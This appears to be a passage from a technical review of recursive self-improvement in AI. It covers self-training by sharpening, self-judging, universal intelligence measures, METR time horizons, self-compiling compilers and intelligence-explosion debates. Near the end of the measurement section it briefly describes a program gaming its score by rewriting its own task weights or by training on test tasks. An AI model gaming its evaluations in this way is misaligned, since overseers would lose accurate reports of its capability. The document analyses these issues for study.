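Zenil and colleagues also argue that open-ended self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models, working out what they predict, and testing the predictions. A neural network that does this internally also qualifies. The mathematics supports only part of this claim. It shows that self-imitation needs some further criterion, but the successor trained on accepted proofs improves without building any explicit model of the world. Zenil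 and colleagues accept that their claim would be undermined by a system that kept making externally verified discoveries in changing fields without either model-building or independent tests.

Most existing self-improving systems judge their changes against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, found this in 69% of the 45 recent systems they surveyed. They also counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields. All but two were in fields where tests, simulations or attempts to reproduce a published result can settle whether work is good. They found none in economics, clinical decision support, history or philosophy, although models answer factual questions in those fields about as well as in many fields that do have loops.

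Tan and colleagues found that ease of checking still predicts the number of loops after controlling for how much models know about each field. This fits the view that improvement needs an outside standard, but researchers' convenience could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer topics where results are easy to check because experiments there are quick to run and publish. Few people may therefore have tried to build such a loop for history.

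### When a model judges its own answers

Chen and colleagues describe a method that improves a model's ability to write code by training it on its own samples, with no checker and no stronger model as a teacher. This result doesn't rule out the view that improvement needs an outside standard of correctness, because the method alters the model's probabilities before drawing the samples. It can use a lower "temperature", which makes likely outputs even more likely, and cut off unlikely words.

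At a temperature of one half, for instance, the method squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first answer rises to 66% after one round of training, 87% after two and 98% after three. Audrey Huang and colleagues call this kind of process "sharpening". In their theory, the model's own probabilities serve as the score, and training shifts its outputs towards the answers that already have the highest probabilities.

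Whether sharpening improves the model depends on whether its most probable answers are right. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 70 of them, the model's most probable answer is right and has a probability of 60%. On the other 30, the most probable answer is wrong and the right answer has a probability of 20%. A single attempt at each question gives an average score of 48. Complete sharpening raises the score to 70 without any outside data. Further sharpening changes nothing, so the sharpened model is a fixed point.

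Sharpening produced this gain but also left the model unable to solve the other 30 questions, where the right answer's probability fell from 20% to zero. With a checker and enough attempts, the model would have solved all 100 questions before sharpening, but only 70 afterwards. A system that expects to get a checker later may therefore do better to keep its unlikely answers.

A guarantee for sharpening also needs an assumption about how likely the model is to produce the favourite answer. If that answer has probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce it once. A multiple-choice question takes few attempts, but a long proof can take far more, because small chances of error at each step compound, as they do over many rewrites.

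Another theory starts from the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Yuda Song and colleagues study the "generation–verification gap", which measures how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them using its own evaluations. The gap can be large for puzzles such as sudoku. But if a model can't produce someone's date of birth, it probably can't recognise the right date either.

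Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Among the accepted answers,

(0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 57%

are right. The odds of a right answer have doubled, because the model accepts right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones. If it were equally likely to accept both, filtering would do nothing, and if it preferred wrong answers, training on the accepted ones would make it worse.

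Improvement in later rounds depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes as a judge. If its mistakes are independent from round to round, the odds double again each time, and the share of right answers rises to 73%, then 84%, and eventually close to 100%. If it always judges the same answer the same way, the wrong answers that passed the first round pass again, and the share stays at 57%. Real judges are presumably somewhere in between. A proof that self-judging keeps improving a model therefore has to assume that the model doesn't keep accepting the same wrong answers, which is hard to justify when the same network writes and judges them.

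More recent work, which Chen and colleagues review, has found both gains and failures. Models that reward their own answers now have some narrow theoretical guarantees. But one study found that rewards based on a model's confidence reinforce its most confident mistakes, as the 30 lost questions suggest they would. In another, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of change per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round made the revisions larger again. The decline alone isn't evidence of failure, since revisions should also become smaller as a text approaches the right answer.

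Under these theories, the basic claim of Zenil and colleagues still holds in a weaker form. A model can improve without a new outside standard if it already contains a useful standard that it isn't fully applying, such as a most probable answer that is reliable or an ability to spot errors. It stops improving once its answers are as good as its judgement allows. Further improvement requires a better judge, and training the model to agree with the old judge doesn't provide one.

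### Twenty-six language models as universal predictors

Some researchers claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. If so, a model might already contain a nearly ideal way of learning from evidence. Zenil and colleagues tested this claim on 26 language model versions from five families, ranging from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters.

As a computable stand-in for Solomonoff induction, they used a mixture of 177,591 simple programs that each generate a sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2, with more weight on the shorter programs. Such a mixture can also include other predictors. If it gives a predictor a weight of w, it needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits than that predictor to encode any sequence. They added a very basic predictor, which looks only at how often each digit has appeared so far, and gave it a weight of 0.1, so the limit is 3.32 bits.

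Every language model exceeded that limit on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model was 4.5 bits behind the basic predictor, the median was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as would a mixture that gave the basic predictor a smaller weight. Three others kept falling further behind. The researchers found no reliable effect of model size, and some results changed when they put spaces between the digits.

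The test is evidence against the claim that these models behave like one particular universal mixture. It shows very little about self-improvement, because none of the models trained a successor, changed any code or used a checker. A program also doesn't need to be a universal predictor to improve itself, since the optimiser that speeds up its own loop can't predict sequences.

The models' departures from the mixture were more alike within a family (correlation 0.47) than between families (0.29). This bears on self-judging because, if the pattern holds for ordinary tasks, a judge from the same family as the model it assesses will tend to miss the same mistakes. Zenil and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because they chose this comparison after an earlier one had shown no difference between families.

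## How to tell whether a program has improved

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct. Judging a whole program is harder, because a rewrite may affect everything the program does. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain in one area comes with a loss in another.

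This is wrong about changes that affect only speed. The optimiser's successor produces the same output as the original in fewer steps, and nothing gets worse. But for changes in behaviour, a theorem in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) supports Yampolskiy. It shows that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. At the first point where two agents act differently, one environment gives full reward forever after the first agent's action and nothing after the second agent's, while another environment does the reverse. A rewrite that changes even one action therefore makes the program worse in some environment.

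The theorem means that nobody can call a change in behaviour an improvement without deciding how much weight to give each environment. Improvement is still possible, because most of these environments will never come up.

Yampolskiy also considers how a program could test abilities above its own level to be an unsolved problem. A program often can if the results are easy to check, as in Mahoney's tests. If a successor wins 750 of 1,000 chess games against its parent, the parent has good evidence that the successor is stronger, even if it can't follow the successor's reasoning. But this is evidence only about play against that opponent. In some games, program A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program that always adopts whichever version beat the last one could therefore return to the version it started with.

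### The Legg–Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a way to weight all environments at once. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is any rule for choosing an action based on the history so far, and an environment is a process that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one example, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round k and earns 2⁻ᵏ if its choice differs from the previous one. An agent that always alternates collects every reward, while one that tosses a coin collects half the total reward on average.

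The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight. The weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to either infinity or zero. Giving simple environments more weight also favours agents that expect simple patterns, the same assumption that exempts some learners from the no-free-lunch theorems. But a complex environment can still be easy. If it has elaborate rules but always gives the maximum reward, any agent does perfectly in it.

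IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose that only chess and poker matter. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 at chess and 0.4 at poker, while agent B expects 0.5 and 0.7. On reference machine U, the shortest program for chess has 2 bits and the shortest for poker has 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On machine V, the lengths are swapped. A therefore has the higher weighted total on U, and B has the higher total on V. Real games need far longer programs, but only the difference in length affects the ranking.

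| Agent | Score on machine U | Score on machine V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.250 | 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.156 |
| B | 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.7 × 1/16 = 0.169 | 0.5 × 1/16 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.206 |

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B on U, but less intelligent on V. A scores 0.4 higher than B at chess and 0.3 lower at poker, so A is ahead overall whenever the weight of chess is more than three quarters of the weight of poker. A is ahead if the programs for the two games are equally long, but B is ahead if the poker program is one bit shorter.

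Changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant C, which matters little for long strings. But here complexity appears in the exponent of each weight, so changing the machine can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^C, or about a million if C is 20 bits.

Leike and Hutter show that the choice of reference machine can push an agent's score close to either extreme. For any agent with a fixed first action, there is a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, which gives no reward forever if the agent starts with that action and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. The agent then scores close to 0, while every agent that starts differently scores close to 1. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score.

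One possible remedy is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translators. But in one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, with the tolerance set at 1/1,000, the biased machine needs only 10 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine, which brings back the original problem.

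### Computability and running time

No program can compute the Legg–Hutter score exactly, because the formula contains K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates it by sampling. If coin tosses choose the bits of a program, the probability of getting any given program is 2 to the power of minus its length. Environments drawn this way already have roughly the right weights, so an agent's average reward over many draws approximates its score. A sample of 10,000 will usually miss an environment that comes up once in a million draws, so the estimate depends almost entirely on simple environments.

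The Legg–Hutter score also doesn't depend on how long an agent takes to choose its actions, as Sunehag points out. A chess program that needs a million years per move gets the same score as one that plays the same moves in a second. A self-improving program could speed itself up a thousandfold, as the optimiser did with its counting, without changing its score.

Some proposals bring time in by changing the weights. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with Levin's Kt, which is the smallest value, over all programs for a string, of

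length of the program + log₂ of its running time.

Under Kt, a 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps gives a value of 120, while a 110-bit program that runs for 32 steps gives 115, so the longer program counts as the simpler description. Kt is computable, though slow to compute, because the search can skip any program that runs for so long that quoting the string directly would give a lower value. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which also favours environments that a computer can simulate quickly. Both changes address only the environment's running time, so the agent can still take unlimited time over each move.

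### What a maximum score implies

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest Legg–Hutter score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is guaranteed the highest score if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

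AIXI isn't computable, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no program can reach the maximum. But a program can get arbitrarily close by storing in a table what AIXI would do for the first k steps, so for any program there is a better one. The proof doesn't help a self-improving program, because it doesn't show how the program could get the table.

At face value, the maximum makes the intelligence explosion in Good's argument impossible, as Hutter (2012) discusses in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, a program can soon learn to play perfectly, and running it faster after that doesn't make its play more intelligent. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every possible game to the end takes too much computation, so programs can keep getting closer without reaching it.

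The scale determines whether this approach looks like an explosion. Suppose the best possible chess program has an intelligence of 1, and the best existing program at time t has an intelligence of I = t. Progress is steady and stops at 1. If we measure intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead, the same programs score 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and the score grows without limit as t approaches 1. Both scales rank programs in the same order. The rescaling also turns Mahoney's bounded goal, 1 − 1/(x + 1), into x + 1, which can rise forever.

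Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because a program that scores 0.001 higher seems only slightly more intelligent. But he adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might determine which survives. Small gains also matter on long tasks, where errors compound.

We can't infer from the existence of a maximum how far below it we are. Hutter doubts that we are close but can't rule it out. If we were, advanced machines would differ from us mainly in speed and available information, and we could record what the machines did and follow it in slow motion.

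### The convergence hypothesis

Hutter expects that competition for computing resources would push a society of artificial agents towards AIXI, as far as their computing power allowed. Yampolskiy goes further, proposing that all self-improving programs aiming at superintelligence will converge on the same software architecture, whatever design they start from. He suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit, different programs will eventually reach it by different routes, then shorten their source code to gain speed until each arrives at the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects the result to be a computable agent similar to AIXI.

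It is doubtful that pressure for speed leads to short code. A program that stores a chess endgame table answers much faster than a short one that has to compute each answer, so pressure for speed would often make programs longer.

Yampolskiy writes that the convergence hypothesis may fail if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach that limit, or if programs specialise in different environments. The first exception partly applies to programs ranked by the Legg–Hutter measure, because their scores have a limit that no program reaches. Tic-tac-toe does have perfect players, but Hutter notes that even this game has many optimal strategies. Convergence is more plausible for programs that run on the same hardware and take the same test, with speed included in the score. Only finitely many programs fit in a fixed memory, so at least one must have the highest score,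 although a self-improving program might never find it.

### Other formal measures

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test in 2010 that an examiner can stop at any time. It starts with simple environments and short sessions. Each new environment is more complex if the agent did well on the last one and simpler if it did badly, so the test spends most of its time on environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. The sessions also get longer, so the estimate of the agent's ability improves the longer the test runs. Because the agent has to act in real time, a faster agent can score higher than a slower one that would make the same choices. The same test can therefore cover very slow and very fast agents.

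Bill Hibbard objected that the Legg–Hutter measure gives too much credit for easy environments. If an agent raises its reward by 0.1 in an environment with a weight of 1/4, its score goes up by 0.025, while mastering a new environment with a complexity of 20 bits adds at most a millionth. In 2011 Hibbard proposed arranging environments into a series of increasingly difficult sets and defining an agent's intelligence as the number of the hardest set it can pass. The range of a predictor in Legg's theorem is a measure of this kind, and a closed program's successors provably gain almost nothing on it. On such a scale, a successor could improve a great deal without raising its score if it still couldn't pass the next set.

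François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. By this measure, a program that has memorised a game gets little credit for playing it well. Sunehag relates this idea to acquisition depth, since it concerns the resources needed to gain an ability rather than to use it.

Chollet's measure becomes hard to apply when a program rewrites its own starting knowledge. In a simplified version of the measure, a system's score is its skill divided by the total bits of relevant knowledge and experience. Suppose a parent program starts with 100 bits of knowledge about a game and needs 900 bits of experience to play it well. It then writes a successor with all 1,000 bits built in, which plays just as well without practice. If the successor counts as a new system, the total is still 1,000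 bits and the score hasn't changed. If only experience counts, the successor's score is infinite. The result depends on what counts as part of the system, and in particular on when the system begins. The measure works better for a successor with an improved method of learning, if someone can supply games that neither version has prepared for.

Sunehag compares systems by their grasp, meaning the performance levels a system can reach at each work budget with a fixed limit on hints. One system dominates another if it can match every level the other reaches with no more work. By this definition, the optimiser's successor dominates the original on any file where the loop takes more work than the single count that replaces it.

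Dominance leaves many pairs of programs unranked. Suppose that chess program P needs 1,000 steps per move to play at club level and a million to play at master level, while Q needs 5,000 and 200,000. P is better with a budget of 2,000 steps and Q is better with 500,000, so neither dominates. A third program that needs 800 and 150,000 would dominate both. Two programs also remain unranked if one is better at chess and the other is better at poker, because neither dominates across both games.

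If a self-improving program accepts only successors that dominate it, it will never get worse on the tasks it has checked, but it will have to reject a successor that is 1% slower on trivial problems and a thousand times faster on hard ones. To accept such a successor, the program needs a way to weight tasks and budgets.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known practical measure uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. METR gives the agent many tasks, mostly in software, for which it has measured or estimated human times. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may still fail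 a task that takes an expert ten hours, and if it succeeds, it may finish in minutes.

In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. On METR's original plot, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase per year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially on the updated plot.

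A simple model connects this measure with Hutter's two scales. Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of getting through each hour's worth of a task without a fatal mistake. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is pᵗ, which falls to one half when t is about 0.69/(1 − p). Apart from the factor of 0.69, this is Hutter's rescaled score. If p is 97.5%, the 50% horizon is about 27 hours. Raising p to 98.75% doubles the horizon to about 55 hours but raises success on one-hour tasks by only 1.25 percentage points, so the improvement is much easier to see on long tasks. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about nine.

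Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on its few failures. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take humans. That month, METR (2026) also reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

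The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that affects long tasks more than short ones could still distort the trend, for example if METR recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks.

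Equal ratios between time horizons also needn't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time doesn't establish that each doubling took the same amount of improvement, or show what caused the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the question of cause.

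### What a program can measure about itself

A self-improving program can't calculate its exact Legg–Hutter score, and Rice's theorem rules out a general test for most properties of its behaviour. But it can estimate the score by sampling, using a pseudo-random generator if the program is closed. It can also run the anytime test if the program's code includes a way to generate environments.

Grasp is easy to measure when the tasks are fixed and the program gets no hints. The program runs both versions, scores the results and counts the steps. Measuring grasp with hints takes much more computation. One successful run gives an upper limit on the work a task needs, but to find the least work with a hint of up to 20 bits, the program might have to try about two million hints.

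A program can apply METR's measure to itself if it has the tasks, the scoring rules and the times humans took. For new tasks, it would need people to supply the times or a way to estimate them. It also must not train its successor on the test tasks, since a successor that has memorised the answers would get a long horizon without being able to do other tasks of the same length.

All these tests take more work as the program improves. If a program fails on one task in 100, a set of 1,000 tasks produces about 10 failures, enough for a rough estimate. If it fails on one in 10,000, the same set will probably produce none, and the results won't show whether the next version is better or worse. Comparing the versions then requires either a far larger set or harder tasks.

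AI systems still seem to be poor at designing harder tests. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a serious obstacle for a program that must invent its own tests in areas that require judgement. It is a smaller obstacle when the program can generate harder problems mechanically, as in factoring larger numbers or playing against stronger versions of itself.

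A self-improving program is better off comparing its versions by pass rate than by whether each one counts as general. Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can change whether an agent counts as general, and calls the tasks responsible "cliff sets". For example, an agent that passes exactly 95% of tasks, weighted by probability, meets a 95% standard. If 0.1% of the probability moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails, it no longer meets the standard, even though its pass rate has fallen by only 0.1 percentage points.

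Testing cannot determine how much chess should count compared with poker, so those weights must come from the people who set the goal or from the program's original text. If the program is allowed to rewrite the weights, it can raise its score without improving at anything. For instance, agent A could raise its score from 0.156 to 0.250 by switching from machine V to machine U while playing both games exactly as before.

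## Whether improvements compound or run out

With an agreed way to score a self-improving program, we can ask whether each gain makes the next one easier to find. Good's argument depends on something like this being true. The standard example of gains that stop is a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) compiling itself.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Suppose S is the source code of a new optimising compiler. An old compiler translates S into a program, C₁, which optimises other programs well but runs slowly because the old compiler produced it. The developers therefore run C₁ on S and get C₂, which is 20% faster. Then they run C₂ on S and get C₃.

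C₁ and C₂ come from the same source code, so they translate any given program the same way, though C₂ does so faster. Both turn S into the same machine code, so C₃ is identical to C₂. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, test it by building it three times in this way and treating a difference between the second and third versions as a sign of a bug.

A correct compiler preserves the behavior of the programs it compiles, including other compilers and itself. Compiling a compiler can therefore make it run faster, but it will still choose the same machine code for any given program. Compilers commonly compile themselves, and *The Compiler Singularity* gives the source code of a small one that can.

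Yampolskiy's optimiser, with gains of perhaps 20% and then 3%, takes several rounds to stop. That could happen if an optimiser works on its own output and one change exposes another. If each later gain is also 15% of the one before, the third is 0.45% and the fourth about 0.07%. The total is then

1.2 × 1.03 × 1.0045 × 1.0007 × … ≈ 1.24,

or a 24% gain, nearly all of it from the first two rounds. Nobody seems to have measured these figures. Yampolskiy credits them to *Brain in a vat cannot break out*, a 2012 essay by Francis Heylighen, and the word "perhaps" marks them as an illustration.

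Some programs gain more than speed when applied to themselves and still reach a fixed point. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura studied specialisers, which take a program and part of its input and write a version of the program with that part built in. Given a program that computes xⁿ and the value n = 3, a specialiser might write one that computes x × x × x. The notation spec(p, a) means the result of specialising program p to input a. An interpreter runs source code directly. Specialising an interpreter to one source program gives a compiled version of that program. Specialising the specialiser to the interpreter gives a compiler. Specialising the specialiser to itself gives G = spec(spec, spec), which turns any interpreter into a compiler.

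Each of these steps produces a different and useful tool. But G(p) = spec(spec, p) for every program p, so

G(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = G.

The next step just gives G again.

A faster compiler could make better choices if it used the time it saved to search for better code. Suppose it has 100 possible instructions and tries every sequence up to some length. It needs to become 100 times faster to try sequences one instruction longer, so a 24% gain in speed adds only about a twentieth of an instruction to that length. The added speed improves the code, but far too little to keep the process going.

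People can also invent new optimisations. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated that 36 years of such work had made typical programs about four times faster. That is one doubling every 18 years, or 4% a year, while hardware improved by about 60% a year. The estimate covers human research in one field, so it is evidence about how hard compilers are to improve, not about self-application. It also counts only gains from translating a given algorithm better. Changing the algorithm can save far more, as the shortcut for the row of cells does.

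In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares the self-optimising compiler to someone who buys a single bond. An investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% who reinvests 80% of the interest earns 4% more each year and doubles the money in about 18 years, while one who spends all the interest still has $100,000. The compiler resembles the second investor because it never uses its extra speed to find further improvements.

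### Hall's threshold of universality

Critics use "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) accepts that experience supports the critics. For 50 years, researchers had built learning programs that did well at first and then stopped making progress. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and new rules for finding them.

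Hall asks whether these programs were below a threshold. A computer with a few basic abilities is universal, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory, while one that lacks them can't, however fast it is. Learning ability might have a similar threshold, which Hall also calls universality, and a program above it could improve itself without limit. If so, the failures of programs below the threshold would be little evidence about programs above it.

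One argument against such a level is that nobody has seen it in an animal. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI. Another is that fast learning requires strong built-in assumptions, which restrict what a program can learn. Hall also notes that being able to build an equal doesn't imply being able to build a superior. People might create a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might do the same, without either ever building anything more intelligent.

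On the other side, Hall points to the gap between modern humans and their closest relatives, the Neanderthals, who had larger brains but whose technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Hall is most convinced by an argument about science as a whole. A single scientist forgets, ages and gets stuck in a way of thinking, but the scientific community tries many assumptions and has no obvious limit on what it can learn. Copies of a machine with human-level intelligence could form such a community, so Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science is already an example of it.

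Hall thinks the average person may be slightly below the threshold. If so, rapid self-improvement would have to wait for a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. Hall also expected progress to be slow because early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". The prediction about jobs has turned out to be wrong. According to a company essay that Chen and colleagues cite, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged by May 2026.

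Science is much stronger evidence that improvement has no ceiling than that it compounds. If each discovery takes twice as long as the one before, a community can eventually learn anything and still slow down forever. Science has also recruited ever more people and has always been able to run experiments, so it is not a closed system. Sunehag cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort was rising across many industries while progress per unit of effort was falling. A growing number of researchers can keep science advancing at a steady rate even if each advance makes the next one harder.

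### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the return on reinvestment

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about whether such gains would arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one AI would leave everything else far behind. *recursive self improvement* summarises Hanson's position as expecting a mostly gradual accumulation of improvements. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later became the main defender of gradual change, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

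In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the dispute as a question about returns on investment, namely how much more ability a program gains by using its abilities to improve itself. The philosopher David Chalmers had called one possible answer the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

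Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show why the exact return matters. Each neutron led on average to k further neutrons. The reaction levelled off when k was below 1. At k = 1.0006 it grew, and the number of neutrons doubled after about 1,155 generations, which took two minutes. Doubling took this long because the growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that the fission products released late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

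The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement if each gain leads to another k times as large. When k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, which is ten times for k = 0.9 and a hundred times for k = 0.99. At k = 1, as in the proportionality thesis, the total grows without limit. So gains that run out can still add up to a large total, and a small change in k near 1 can change that total greatly.

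In the "intelligence fizzle", one of three positions Yudkowsky sets out, k is below 1 because most search problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. Suppose 1,000 units of work return log₂ 1,000, or 9.966 units. If the program adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 9.980, and the next attempt changes the result by only 0.00002.

This calculation restarts from the same 1,000 units each time. If a program instead builds on all its earlier work, logarithmic returns make its improvement slower and slower, but they don't by themselves impose a ceiling. Suppose its ability is log₂ of its total work so far, and it works at a speed equal to its ability. Going from an ability of 10 to 11 then takes about 100 units of time, and going from 20 to 21 takes about 51,000.

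The second position, "intelligence combustion", has k slightly above 1. The world economy already contains intelligent people who reinvest what they produce, and it grows roughly exponentially. AI would raise the growth rate, but no single AI would contribute more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

Under the third position, the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1. People have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms. Yudkowsky adds that human evolution didn't need ten times as long for each successive advance in intelligence. But *New report*, a summary of the paper, notes that the pressure of natural selection on our ancestors was probably increasing, so equal periods may not represent equal effort. Estimating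 k from the fossil record therefore also requires an estimate of that pressure.

An AI might also have better uses for its abilities than improving itself. Yampolskiy describes a later argument by Hall that an AI should earn money by doing useful work and buy better hardware or software, because it couldn't compete with a company such as Intel at improving them. This argument favours Hanson's picture of gains spread across an economy, but it stops applying once the AI is better than its suppliers at designing what it needs.

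### Growth below, at and above the threshold

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, express the threshold as an exponent. Let I be capability, and suppose it grows at the rate

dI/dt = a × Iᵖ,

where a is a positive constant. Doubling the capability multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(p − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. The table starts from I = 1 with a = 0.1 per year.

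| Exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Each doubling takes longer, with no ceiling |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |

When p is above 1, the doubling times form a series with a finite sum, so capability becomes infinite by the time

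I₀^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1)),

where I₀ is the starting capability. Jafari and colleagues prove that this is also an upper limit on the time if growth is at least that fast. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. With p = 1/2, capability is 36 after a century, compared with about 22,000 for p = 1. Diminishing returns in this sense are compatible with endless improvement.

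No real quantity becomes infinite, so a program with p above 1 must eventually stop following the equation. Jafari and colleagues look for that point in physical limits such as power, cooling and memory bandwidth.

The exponent also depends on the scale. In Hutter's chess example, the same steady progress has p = 0 on the original scale and p = 2 on the rescaled one, where the growth rate equals the square of the score. This contradicts Jafari and colleagues' claim that the exponent is unchanged by any increasing rescaling of the individual benchmark losses.

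A further problem with their own scale is that capability on a single benchmark can't become infinite. It rises by 1 whenever the ratio of a model's loss to the lowest possible loss falls by a factor of about 2.7. That ratio can't fall below 1, so a model whose loss is three times the minimum can gain at most ln 3, or about 1.1 units. A measured value of p is informative only if people have a reason, independent of the growth curve, to care about equal steps on the scale.

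### Blum's speed-up theorem

Endless growth also requires an endless supply of better programs, which some tasks provably have. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that there is a yes-or-no problem with no fastest program. For every program that solves it, another takes at most the logarithm of the first program's number of steps, on all but finitely many inputs. If the first takes 2^1,000,000 steps on a large enough input, the second takes no more than a million. The second program can be sped up in the same way, and so on forever.

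The speed-ups must run out on any single input, since a program can't take less than one step. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each faster program may be slow on a longer list of inputs and become faster only on larger ones.

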